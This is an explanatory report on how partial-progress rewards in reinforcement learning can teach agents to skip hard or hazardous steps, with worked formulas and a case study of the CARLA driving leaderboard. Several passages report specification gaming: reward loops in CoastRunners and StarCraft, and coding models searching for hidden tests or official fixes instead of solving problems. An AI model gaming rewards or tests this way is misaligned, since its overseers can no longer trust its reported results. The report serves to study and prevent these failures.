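# Partial-progress rewards and the incentive to avoid hazardous or difficult subtasks

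## Why designers reward partial progress, and what can go wrong

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems, such as robots, game-playing programs and language models, by trial and error. The system acts, a program or a person scores the result with a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The most natural choice is often a single reward for finishing the task, but an untrained system almost never finishes, so it may never receive that reward. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for partial progress, which can make a hard task learnable. However, when the next step is risky or difficult, a system may score higher by doing only the easy part than by attempting the rest.

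### A robot, a parcel and a gap

In a simple example, a robot must carry a parcel down a corridor to a door, jumping a gap in the floor halfway along. The robot's control program is the *agent*. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, which includes the robot's position and speed and whether it still holds the parcel. At each step the agent chooses an action according to a rule called its *policy*, which is usually a neural network. An *episode* is one run, from the start until the robot delivers the parcel, falls or reaches a time limit.

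The *return* is the total reward of one episode. Many designers also use a *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after twenty steps adds 0.99²⁰, about 0.82, to the return. Chance affects every episode, such as whether the robot slips, so designers train the robot to raise the expected return, the average over many episodes.

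### Why a completion reward may teach nothing at first

A *completion reward* might give 1 for a parcel at the door and 0 for everything else. Suppose the untrained robot moves at random. It reaches the gap in one episode out of 20, clears it once in 50 tries, and then finds the door one time in ten, which works out to one delivery in 10,000 episodes. A designer who runs a thousand episodes will most likely see only zeros, which give no information about which behaviour was better. If the designer adds a reward of 0.3 for reaching the edge of the gap, about 50 of the thousand episodes receive some reward, and training can use the difference in scores. The 0.3 is called *partial credit*, and adding such rewards to the original one to speed up learning is called *reward shaping*.

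Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, encountered this problem with a simulated robot arm that had 7.5 seconds to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when only the finished stack earned a reward. The researchers then rewarded stages of the task, giving 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick, 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 centimetres, and 1.0 for the stack. With credit for grasping, the arm slowly learned to grasp. Adding credit for reaching made this much faster, but the arm still got no further than grasping. It learned the whole task only when the researchers also added rewards that rose smoothly as the hand neared the brick and as the brick neared its destination.

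Partial credit does not automatically help. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a small language model to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each, which it could not do at the start. Two of the methods they tried score intermediate steps, and both failed. These methods score a step by how much it raises the chance of a correct final answer, and estimate that chance by running further attempts from that point. When none of those attempts succeeded, every step scored zero. Using stronger helper models made at least half of the step scores non-zero, but training still failed, which Prakash and Buvanesh attributed to a mismatch between the helpers and the model being trained. At a minimum, then, an untrained policy must sometimes earn partial credit without finishing the task, as the robot can with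 its 0.3 at the edge.

### How training uses the score

Most of the methods in this report are *policy-gradient* methods. The trainer runs the policy, computes each attempt's *advantage* (how much better it scored than some baseline), and adjusts the network to make actions from attempts with a positive advantage more probable and actions from attempts with a negative one less probable. Attempts with an advantage of zero don't change the network.

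Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training language models on mathematics, takes its baseline from the attempts themselves. The policy makes several attempts at one task, and the trainer compares each reward with the group's average:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / (std(R) + ε)

Here Rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, std(R) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a small constant that keeps the division stable. The original formula has no ε, but *LatentRevise* (2026) describes the version above as common. If one robot in a group of eight delivers its parcel, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. If four deliver, each success gets +1 and each failure −1. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from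 Human Feedback* (2025), dividing by the standard deviation biases the method by giving extra weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail.

When no attempt succeeds, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from such an *all-fail group*, but the group still uses computing time. All-fail groups are common when the *verifier*, a program such as a set of unit tests, returns only pass or fail. *Tev* (2026), a paper on training environments for long tasks, cites a finding that only about half of all tasks produce any variation in reward under pass/fail scoring. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's record of training runs on one or a few graphics processors, Verma (2026) lists a reward stuck at zero among the main symptoms of a broken run. Verma advises checking the variance within groups first and points to chapters including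 one on partial credit.

Partial credit provides a training signal when every attempt fails, but what it teaches depends on how it is scored. Suppose eight robots all fail to deliver a parcel. Four stop at the edge and keep their 0.3 credit. The other four jump and fall, and they end with 0 because the designer scores the final position. The advantages are +1 for stopping and −1 for jumping, so the update makes jumping rarer, although no parcel can arrive without a jump. Shrinking the credit to 0.03 barely helps, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels its size. The same cancellation appears in *Tev*, where the partial credit becomes the entire objective in a group with no passing attempt. If a robot that falls keeps the 0.3 it has already earned, all eight score the same and the update does not discourage jumping. A *hazardous step*, such as this jump, is one that may fail, with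 the agent losing credit, time or the rest of the episode if it does.

For tasks that no program can check, people can supply the judgement. In the version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) describe in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a person watches two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to assign rewards that predict these choices, and the policy trains on those rewards. People can reward partial progress this way without anyone planning it, for example by preferring a clip of a robot at the gap to one of a robot wandering in circles.

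### Specification gaming

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term, which many researchers call reward hacking, as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They attribute the fault to the task specification, not the learning algorithm. They add that the problem can grow as algorithms improve, because a weaker algorithm may not find the loophole.

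Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) defined this idea formally in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A true reward measures what the designer wants, and a proxy reward is used in training. The pair is *hackable* if one policy can score higher than another under the proxy but lower under the true reward. Their example is a robot with three rooms to clean, each worth 1 to the robot's owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner would rather have the two rooms cleaned. Skalse and colleagues also proved that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, any two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

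A designer of partial credit can respond to this in two ways. They can look for progress rewards that leave the ranking of policies unchanged, as potential-based shaping aims to do. Or they can accept that the proxy and the true reward rank some policies differently, and check whether training is likely to reach those policies. Stopping at the edge of a gap is such a policy, because a robot learns to reach the edge before it learns to jump.

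### Three forms of avoidance

In this report, *avoidance* means a learned policy's failure to attempt a step that the task requires. It takes three forms, which need different fixes.

**Stopping after the easy part.** The robot walks to the gap, collects its 0.3 and stands there. Whether this earns more than jumping depends on its chance of clearing the gap. The break-even probability is the chance at which both options earn the same on average. Popov and colleagues saw this kind of failure while designing their rewards, when an arm picked up its brick but did not stack it. The arm earned grasping credit for as long as it held the brick, and would have lost that credit before the stacking reward began.

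A policy that stops partway through a task may have an incentive to stop there, or it may never have discovered the next step, and its behavior can look the same in both cases. When Popov and colleagues started some episodes with the brick already in the gripper, some arms learned the full task from the grasping and stacking rewards alone, where learning had been very slow before. At least part of the obstacle with that reward was therefore discovering the next step.

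When an agent can collect a partial-progress reward repeatedly, it may do that instead of finishing the task. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes the best-known case. An agent was trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but none directly for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without needing to finish the race.

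Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets as a shaping reward, but Clark and Amodei had not added them for training. The targets were part of the game's own scoring, and Clark and Amodei had assumed that a high score would mean a good race. A designer who borrows an existing score can therefore reward partial progress without realizing it. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) stress that the environment contributed to the problem, since the same reward might have led the boat along the course if the targets had not reappeared. They report a similar loop in the combat game StarCraft II, where researchers had rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some enemy shields regenerate, and the agents learned to let them recover and then hit them again.

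The dungeon game NetHack shows why designers keep taking this risk. Victory is so rare that rewarding it alone gives no usable signal, so researchers commonly train on the game's score. Dharna and colleagues write that in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters instead of descending. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022) attributes this behavior to teams that pursued score at the expense of progress. Not all of it was learned, since the entries included hand-written bots.

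**Substituting an easier action.** Another of Popov and colleagues' arms flipped its brick over instead of picking it up. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face while the arm was not touching the brick, and flipping the brick raised that face. Popov and colleagues attribute the behavior to a grasping reward that used the wrong reference point on the brick. In either case, the designers had measured the wrong thing, and a better measurement fixes the problem. It would not have helped with the arm that kept hold of its brick, because that arm had really grasped the brick and stood to lose reward by letting go.

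The boat and brick examples come from simulations in 2016 and 2017. They were reported because they were striking, so they don't show how often avoidance occurs. Substitution, at least, persists in current language models. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier coding models hard problems in an environment from which the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out, by searching the project's history for the official fix or the disk for hidden tests. These attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models learned the shortcut in training environments that did leak answers, but the experiment does not isolate that cause. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a test in which a data-entry job has an item missing, and the gaming response is to invent an entry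 instead of reporting the problem.

### When the designer should want avoidance

A robot that stops at the gap is not always at fault. If a fall would only scratch its casing and delay a parcel, the designer probably wants it to jump even at poor odds. If people walk underneath, the designer wants it to stop and call for help, and a policy that jumps because its reward gives a fall zero instead of a penalty is defective. A coding agent may also be right to decline to run an irreversible command on a live database. The robot's stopping is therefore not enough to show that the reward is wrong. An observer also has to know the robot's chance of clearing the gap and how much harm a fall would do, and then check whether the reward ranks jumping and stopping in the order the designer would.

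## Calculating when avoidance earns more than trying

Before choosing reward values, a designer has to decide how much an unfinished task is worth and how much completion probability to give up for better partial results. A parcel left at the edge of a gap is worth nothing to the person waiting for it, but a security robot that has checked five of six offices has done most of its job. Suppose one policy checks all six offices in 60 percent of episodes and gets stuck at the first door in the rest, while another checks all six in 50 percent and five in the rest. Most building managers would choose the second policy, but a designer who rewards only completion is choosing the first, perhaps without realizing it.

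### The break-even probability

Take a robot at the edge of the gap and measure everything from the credit it holds now. Let p be its chance of completing the task if it tries, R the reward that success would add, L what it would lose by failing, and A what it would earn by avoiding the attempt. Trying earns pR − (1 − p)L on average, so it pays when

pR − (1 − p)L > A, which is the same as p > (A + L) / (R + L).

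The fraction on the right is the *break-even probability*. If A is as large as R, the fraction reaches 1, and trying can't earn more than avoidance at any level of skill.

Suppose the robot earned 4 points for reaching the edge, and delivery would add 6. If it keeps the 4 points after a fall, then L = 0, A = 0 and the break-even probability is 0. Any chance of success then justifies the jump, even if reaching the edge had earned 400 points, because credit that the agent keeps either way gives it no reason to avoid the attempt. If a fall wipes out the 4 points, L = 4 and the break-even probability rises to 4/10, or 0.4. If the robot can also earn 2 points by staying where it is, A = 2 and the break-even probability rises to 6/10, or 0.6.

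An attempt may also use energy or time. If this reduces the agent's reward by c whether or not the attempt succeeds, the break-even probability rises to (A + L + c) / (R + L). With R = 6, c = 1.5 and A = L = 0, it is 0.25. A penalty for each time step raises the break-even probability only if stopping ends the episode, because a robot that stands still until the time limit is penalized too.

An agent therefore has a reason to avoid a subtask only if failing loses reward, trying itself reduces reward, or it can earn reward by doing something else. A designer who suspects that a reward encourages avoidance can check the code for these conditions. The first applied to the robots in the previous section that kept 0.3 at the edge but ended with 0 after a fall. Delivery brought their total to 1, so success gained them R = 0.7, failure lost them L = 0.3, and the break-even probability was 0.3. Before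 training, the robot delivers after only one jump in 500, so its p is 0.002. Practice might raise p to 0.9, but training responds to the current p. Because that is far below break-even, training makes jumping rarer.

The formula also works in reverse. A designer who wants the agent to try only above some probability q can solve for the loss:

L = (qR − A) / (1 − q)

With R = 6 and A = 0, a threshold of q = 0.5 requires a loss of 6, and q = 0.9 requires 54. The required loss grows quickly as q nears 1, which is one reason the driving-score penalties in the next section are hard to set.

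Suppose the robot must cross two gaps in a row to make a delivery. It clears each with probability 0.6, loses 4 points if it falls, and earns 6 for the delivery. Its chance of clearing both is 0.36, which is below the break-even probability of 0.4, so it stays put. The designer now pays 3 of the 6 points after the first gap. Crossing that gap and stopping earns 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.2 points on average, so the robot attempts it. At the second gap, a fall would forfeit those 3 points as well as the usual 4, while success would earn only 3 more. The break-even probability there is 0.7, so the robot stops. The partial credit has moved the avoidance from the first gap to the second. If the robot kept the 3 points after a fall, the break-even probability at the second gap would be 4/7, or about 0.57, and it would try to cross.

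### What a loop is worth

An agent that can collect the same reward repeatedly has an alternative income, and its value goes into the formula as A. Suppose a loop yields one point every ten steps for ever, starting ten steps from now, and the discount factor is 0.99. Its value is

0.99¹⁰ + 0.99²⁰ + 0.99³⁰ + … = 0.99¹⁰ / (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 9.5.

The agent would do better to keep circling than to finish the task for a reward of 8, even if it could finish at once and with certainty. If finishing takes 50 steps, discounting multiplies the reward by 0.605, so the reward must exceed 15.6 to make finishing the better choice. If the attempt also has a 50% chance of ending the episode with no reward, the reward for finishing must exceed 31.

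Designers sometimes raise the discount factor so that a distant goal counts for more, but this also makes the loop more valuable. At 0.999 the same loop is worth about 99, and a guaranteed finish 50 steps away must give a reward of about 105 to beat it. With no discounting and a limit of 1,000 steps, the loop yields up to 100 points, and the best plan may be to circle until just before the limit and then finish. A designer who measured only the completion rate would not notice the circling, because the agent still finishes.

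Stopping an agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly is usually safer than offering a larger reward for reaching the goal. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (2021) assumes that an agent can visit each subgoal only once per episode, which rules out loops of this kind. Under that assumption, rewarding subgoals reduces the computation needed to find a policy that reaches the goal, but when several routes exist, the agent may not find the shortest one. The boat race in the previous section violated the assumption because its targets reappeared.

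### Tiered Reward

An agent can also collect reward by standing still. If a state gives reward r at every step, staying there forever is worth r/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. *Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2024) bases a method on this sum for tasks in which an agent must reach good states and avoid bad ones.

They sort states into tiers. In the simplest case there are three: obstacles, goals, and a background tier that contains everything else. Reaching a goal or an obstacle ends the task. The reward for each tier must satisfy

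r(obstacle) < r / (1 − γ) < r(goal).

A goal must be worth more than wandering in the background for ever, and an obstacle must be worth less. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the rewards are −1 for each background step, −5 for lava and +10 for the goal. Wandering for ever is then worth −10, so lava is the better option even though its penalty is larger than that of a single step. An agent twenty steps from the goal would score about −7.6 by walking there and −5.5 by stepping into adjacent lava.

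One policy *dominates* another if, at every point in time, it is at least as likely to have reached the goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and at some point it does strictly better on at least one of the two. Zhou and colleagues proved that no policy dominates the one that earns the most under a three-tier reward built with this method. To use the method, the designer doesn't need to know how likely each action is to succeed. Ranking lava below background and background below the goal is not enough to rule out dominated policies. When the researchers drew 1,000 such rewards at random for a small grid world, 90.5 percent led to a dominated policy.

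However, the guarantee doesn't settle how the agent should handle risk. If every route to the goal might end in an obstacle, a policy that never tries has no chance of hitting one, so no riskier policy can dominate it. Whether the agent tries depends on values that the inequality doesn't fix. With γ still 0.9, a reward of −1 per step and a goal worth 0, waiting at the gap for ever is worth −10, which is 10 less than a successful jump that reaches the goal. Jumping is then better than waiting if the probability of success is above 0.17 when a fall is worth −12, or above 0.8 when a fall is worth −50. Both settings satisfy the inequality, so the designer still has to choose between them.

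For tasks with subgoals, the method uses more tiers, and every reward is zero or negative. Each tier's reward must be lower than the next tier's reward divided by (1 − γ). An agent that stops halfway keeps receiving negative rewards, so it has no positive rewards to lose by continuing. Zhou and colleagues describe the result as a ratchet that pushes the agent upwards and discourages it from falling back. In their tests, agents learned faster with this method than with a plain step penalty on several navigation tasks, including one that required collecting four flags in order.

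The range of rewards grows very quickly with the number of tiers. With five tiers and γ = 0.99, the rewards in one version are 0, −5, −505, −50,505 and −5,050,505. Neural-network training usually needs rewards on a small scale, and compressing these into the range from −1 to 0 leaves the top two tiers about a millionth apart. In one environment, using more than five tiers slowed learning. The researchers blamed this compression, even though they had lowered γ to 0.5 to reduce it. The difference in reward is smallest for the last step before the goal, which is a problem if that step is the hard one.

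### Putting a price on giving up

Researchers in automated planning met the same problem in a different form. They model tasks as *Markov decision processes* (MDPs), which list the states, the actions and the probability of each outcome. Many classical methods look for the policy with the lowest expected cost of reaching a goal, and assume that some policy reaches it with certainty. That assumption fails if the agent can't be sure of avoiding *dead ends*, states from which the goal can't be reached. Every policy may then have an infinite expected cost, which would make comparing costs useless.

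Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, considered assigning a finite penalty D to dead ends. Done naively, this can make a state that can still reach the goal look worse than a dead end. Suppose D = 10 and a state's only action costs 1.1, reaches the goal one time in ten and otherwise leads to a dead end. The state's expected cost is 1.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.1, compared with 10 for a dead end. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up in any state by accepting the penalty D. Their example is a concert in another city, where missing it wastes the price of the ticket, so giving up is better once the trip would cost more than that.

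Under this rule, an attempt that reduces reward by c and succeeds with probability p is worthwhile when c + (1 − p)D < D, or p > c/D. With D = 500 and c = 50, the agent gives up when its chance of success is below 10 percent. This is the break-even formula with a penalty for trying and no extra loss for failing, because giving up and failing carry the same penalty. A robot that stops at the gap and a robot that falls onto someone both receive the penalty D. If the fall is worse, the designer must add a separate penalty for it.

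A finite penalty for failure can also favour a risky route over a safe one. In an example from Kolobov and colleagues, the safe route costs 3 and always reaches the goal, while the risky route costs 1 and reaches it half the time. If the penalty D is 4, both have an expected cost of 3. If D is between 2 and 4, the agent takes the risky route, and if D is below 2, it gives up at once. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2026), in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, give an example where the agent prefers a route that is less reliable and also costs more when it succeeds. The safe route costs 20 and always succeeds. The risky route succeeds 40 percent of the time at a cost of 25, and otherwise fails after spending only 5. With a penalty of 10, the risky route has a lower expected cost, 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 15 = 19, because failing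 early saves the agent the cost of the remaining steps. A reinforcement learning designer who combines a step penalty with a mild penalty for failure can create the same incentive.

Raising D fixes any one of these cases. Kolobov and colleagues proved that for each task there is a threshold above which the best policies are those that would be best if failure were infinitely bad. They knew of no principled way to find the threshold but thought it easy to guess in practice, and D = 500 was high enough in all 21 of their benchmark problems. This is less reassuring for someone choosing one penalty for many tasks than for someone who can inspect a small model of the task. Freire and Delgado (2017) proved in *GUBS* that for any fixed D there is a task in which the agent prefers the policy less likely to reach the goal, and that the same holds for any fixed discount factor. Crispino, Freire and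 Delgado point out in *Compromissos arbitrários entre custo e probabilidade à meta* that the preferred policy may have no chance of reaching the goal.

### Ranking completion first

When failure means death, as on a climb of Everest, no finite penalty seems right. For such cases, Kolobov and colleagues suggest first maximising the chance of reaching the goal, then choosing, from the policies that do so, the one with the lowest cost on successful attempts.

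This ranking does not account for partial results. *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications* (Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, 2015) adds partial progress as a middle objective. Its method first maximizes the probability of completing the task. Among the policies that reach that maximum, it maximizes expected progress, and among those that tie on progress, it minimizes expected cost.

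The designer writes the task in a formal logic, and a program turns it into a chart of stages. Moving to a stage nearer completion counts as progress only if the robot can't return to the earlier stage. This keeps total progress finite and prevents the robot from earning progress by going in a loop.

The order of the objectives matters. Lacerda and colleagues warn that maximising progress alone may select a policy that is very likely to get close to completion but has no chance of reaching it, which the previous section described as stopping after the easy part. Minimising cost alone can be worse, because the lowest-cost policy may be to make the task impossible as soon as possible.

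The test case was an office robot that had to visit three rooms without entering an area that it might block, such as a fire exit. Each door was open with probability 0.9. A direct path between two points led into the forbidden area 20 percent of the time, so the best policy took a detour. It completed the task with probability 0.729 (0.9³), the chance that all three doors were open. When the robot found a closed door, it went on to the nearest unvisited room, although it could no longer complete the full task. With a reward only for completing the full task, it would have had no reason to continue.

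With this ranking, the designer still has to decide what counts as progress, and a measure based on stages ignores whether one room matters more than another. *This Time the Robot Settles for a Cost* (Lahijanian, Almagor and colleagues, 2015) instead lets the user assign penalties to the unmet parts of a task. Strict priority for completion also favours the jump whenever it is the only way to the door, even if the chance of delivery is only 1 percent. Harm from a fall counts only if the designer has made avoiding it part of the task.

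These calculations also need a model of the task and can be slow. The office example, with about 10,000 states, took nine minutes. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) learns the first objective, the probability of completion, from experience, without a model and without translating the goal into rewards. Its estimates are guaranteed to converge to the true maximum probabilities, but only for tasks without "end components", sets of states that an agent can choose never to leave. For example, a robot that can wait indefinitely at the edge of a gap is in an end component. *Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning* (2026) covers tasks written in the same logic as the office example, again by maximising the chance of reaching a finished state. Neither method ranks partial results.

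### How much completion to give up

Strict ranking can be far too cautious. Freire and Delgado imagine someone who wants to cross a river above a waterfall. Swimming is risky, but less so the further upstream the swimmer starts, and the nearest bridge is 10,000 metres away. A planner that puts completion first always sends the person to the bridge, even if swimming from a point halfway there would be almost completely safe.

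One remedy is *slack*, the amount a policy may fall short on the first objective to do better on the second. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) introduced it for planning in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* and tested it on semi-autonomous driving. The ranking of objectives and the slack can depend on the situation. Wray and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer might put quality first with no slack at a critical stage, and cost first with some slack at other stages. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the idea to learned policies. Its method keeps the policies that score within a chosen tolerance of the best on one objective, then compares those on the next.

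Roche and colleagues let the designer set a minimum probability of success, and the planner minimises the average cost of successful attempts. They compared this with a method that imposes the same minimum but adds a penalty for dead ends. On a driving problem with flat tyres, a penalty of 50 produced a success rate of about 0.94 even when the designer asked for only 0.15, and a penalty of 100 produced certain success whatever the designer asked for. The penalty controlled the result, and the stated minimum had little effect. Their own method stayed close to the requested probability. However, it ignores what happens in failed attempts, so it is better suited to a drone that might crash in an empty field than to one that might crash into a crowd.

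A designer who needs a single reward can set a similar limit through the size of that reward. In Freire and Delgado's method, an attempt scores a fixed bonus K for reaching the goal plus a bounded score that falls as cost rises. If the bounded score ranges from 0 to 1, the agent will accept a lower completion probability only if it is more than K/(K + 1) times the higher one. With K = 1, the agent might give up as much as half its chance of completion. With K above 89, it would never trade a 0.90 chance for 0.89, whatever the difference in cost. In *Planning with Formal Reachability Guarantees in Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead-Ends*, Roche, Chanel and Watanabe (2026) derive a formula for a goal reward large enough to guarantee a chosen completion probability.

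Partial credit needs a different bound, because a failed attempt can earn a lot of it. Suppose the partial credit in one episode always totals between 0 and B, completion adds K, and there is no discounting. Switching from the most reliable policy to any other gains at most B in partial credit and loses K times the drop in completion probability. The completion probability of the policy with the highest expected return is therefore at most B/K below that of the most reliable policy. If credits total at most 1 and completion adds 20, the bound is 0.05. For the robot that earns 0.3 at the edge and 1 at the door, it is 0.3, which matches the earlier break-even probability. Repeatable credit has no such limit, because B grows with every trip around the loop.

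## Setting penalties for failure: the evidence from automated driving

The CARLA Leaderboard is a public contest in which research teams submit programs that must drive long routes through simulated towns in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Each route contains around a hundred scripted situations, such as a construction site blocking the lane or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The organisers had to decide how much credit to give for an unfinished route and how heavily to penalise a collision. Under version 2.0 of their rules, most programs would have scored higher by stopping after a kilometre or two than by driving on.

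### Why parking the car raised the score

According to the CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, a program's driving score on a route was the percentage of the route it completed, multiplied by a penalty factor. The factor started at 1, and each infraction multiplied it by a coefficient: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. A car that hit two vehicles and completed the route scored 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.

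Completion grows by addition while the penalties compound, so on a long route the penalties win. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out when a car should stop. Let L be the length of the route in kilometres, x the fraction that the car drives before stopping, and I the factor by which an average kilometre's infractions multiply the score. The expected score is then roughly

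S(x) = 100 · x · I^(xL).

The slope of this curve is 100 · I^(xL) · (1 + xL ln I). Because I is less than 1, ln I is negative, and the slope falls to zero at

x = −1 / (L ln I).

Beyond that point, driving further lowers the score, because the added penalties outweigh the added completion. For their own program, Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated L = 10.295 and I = 0.43, which gives x = 0.115, or a stop after 1.18 km. On routes of this length, stopping early raises the score whenever I is below 0.907. Even a program whose only mistake was hitting one vehicle every five kilometres would fall below that threshold. The best stopping distance, −1/ln I, doesn't depend on route length, so the same program should stop after 1.18 km on a 5 km route or a 50 km route.

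Since I and L were only estimates, the researchers set the car's target speed to zero after 1.5 km. On the 20 official validation routes, average completion fell from 68.5 to 11.5 percent and the driving score rose from 0.96 to 5.10. A version of the program trained without data from the test town showed the same pattern, with completion falling from 50.2 to 10.9 percent and the score rising from 1.08 to 3.73. The car drove no better than before. (The formula predicts a score near zero for the longer drives. It uses the average number of infractions, and a few lucky runs can pull up the mean of a score that multiplies penalties.)

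The researchers added this stop by hand to TransFuser++, a program that had learned to drive by imitating a rule-based planner, not from a reward. The case shows that stopping gave the highest score and that people who wanted a high score discovered this. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning would have discovered it too.

Zimmerlin and colleagues also noted that none of the good entries had completed more than 18.1 percent of the official test routes, and concluded that all of these programs stopped early, either explicitly or implicitly. Low completion alone is weak evidence for that, because in their own tests UniAD, which had no programmed stop, completed only 1.4 percent of the validation routes. The organisers of the CARLA Leaderboard provided better evidence when they announced new rules for March 2025. They said that participants had learned over time that ending a route early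 was the best way to get a high score.

### Two repairs, and what they leave open

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed a *normalized driving score*, which multiplies completion by I, the penalty for an average kilometre, rather than the penalty accumulated over the whole drive. The score is then about 100 · x · I, which rises linearly with distance driven. Because this change raises everyone's score, they also made the penalties harsher in their tests by multiplying each coefficient by 0.2. The coefficient for hitting a pedestrian, for example, fell from 0.5 to 0.1. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) adopted the normalized score for the long validation routes.

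The organisers chose a different formula. In the CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty factor is

P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ),

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is their weight: 1.0 for a pedestrian, 0.70 for another vehicle, 0.60 for a fixed object, 0.40 for a red light and 0.25 for a stop sign. If a car collects k weighted infractions per kilometre, its score after a fraction x of the route is 100x / (1 + kxL). The slope is 100 / (1 + kxL)², which is always positive, so a car with a constant infraction rate always gains by driving on.

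Under the new formula, driving further can add few points. If all the infractions behind the estimate I = 0.43 were collisions with vehicles, there would be 1.65 collisions per kilometre. The score would then be 4.9 points at the old stopping place, 7.2 halfway along the route and 7.7 at the end, so the second half of the route would add about half a point.

Hazards are also spread unevenly along a road. The following example applies CARLA's published formula, though the calculation is not CARLA's own. Suppose a car has completed 90 percent of a route without an infraction and comes to a place where it may hit a pedestrian. If it parks, it scores 90. If it drives on, it scores 100 if it avoids the pedestrian, or 50 if it hits the pedestrian and then finishes. With a collision probability of q, driving on scores 100 − 50q on average, which is less than 90 when q is above 20 percent. The old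 rule also halved the score for a first pedestrian collision, so its threshold was the same. Under the new formula, a steady accumulation of infractions no longer gives the car a reason to stop, but a single hazard near the end of a clean drive still can.

If a car has completed a fraction x of its route and has infractions with a total weight of W, stopping improves its expected score only when its chance of hitting the pedestrian exceeds (1 − x)(2 + W). At 90 percent of the route, this threshold is 50 percent when W = 3, and when W = 8 the car gains nothing by stopping even if it is certain to hit the pedestrian. Under the old rule, the threshold at the same point was 20 percent however badly the car had driven. The new formula discourages early stopping partly by reducing the penalty for each further collision.

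Other rules also affect the choice. A car that drives too slowly compared with nearby traffic receives a penalty of up to 0.4, applied when it completes each quarter of the route. A car that parks at 90 percent avoids the last of these penalties. If it instead crept through the final quarter and received the full 0.4, it would score only 71 even without a collision. Some scenarios can block a car indefinitely, and being stuck in one for four minutes also carries a 0.4 penalty. That would reduce the parked car's score from 90 to 64 and raise the threshold from 20 to 71 percent. However, the Leaderboard ends a route when a car takes no action for 180 seconds and lists no penalty for this, so a parked car can apparently end its route before the four minutes are up.

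A car with a 20 percent chance of hitting someone should stop. The designer wants it to brake, wait until the pedestrian has gone and then finish the route, but it gets 90 points for giving up. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem with rewarding distance this way by comparing two taxi services. One always drops its passengers halfway to their destination, while the other completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting out. Both average 50 percent progress, but the researchers would much rather use the second for their own commutes.

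Moving credit from distance to arrival without raising the collision penalty creates the opposite problem, because a car can then score more by hitting a pedestrian and finishing than by parking. If CARLA reserved half of its points for arrival, a car parked at 90 percent of the route would score 45, while one that hit the pedestrian and finished would still score 50. The normalized score has a similar weakness. On a 10 km route with the original coefficient of 0.5, a car that hits one pedestrian and finishes scores 93, compared with 90 for parking at 90 percent. With the harsher coefficient of 0.1, the car that hits the pedestrian scores 79, but parking has the higher expected score only if the chance of a collision is above 49 percent.

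Both CARLA formulas are still in use, so anyone comparing driving scores has to check which one each paper used. *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning with Applications onto Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the old multiplicative penalties. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) uses the new formula and tests on the long validation routes because the official test server is inactive. In this comparison, the system that drove further also scored higher. TransFuser++ had a route completion of 39.3 percent and scored 4.44, while a version with an added collision-warning signal had a route completion of 41.9 percent and scored 5.07.

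### How much crash risk a reward accepts

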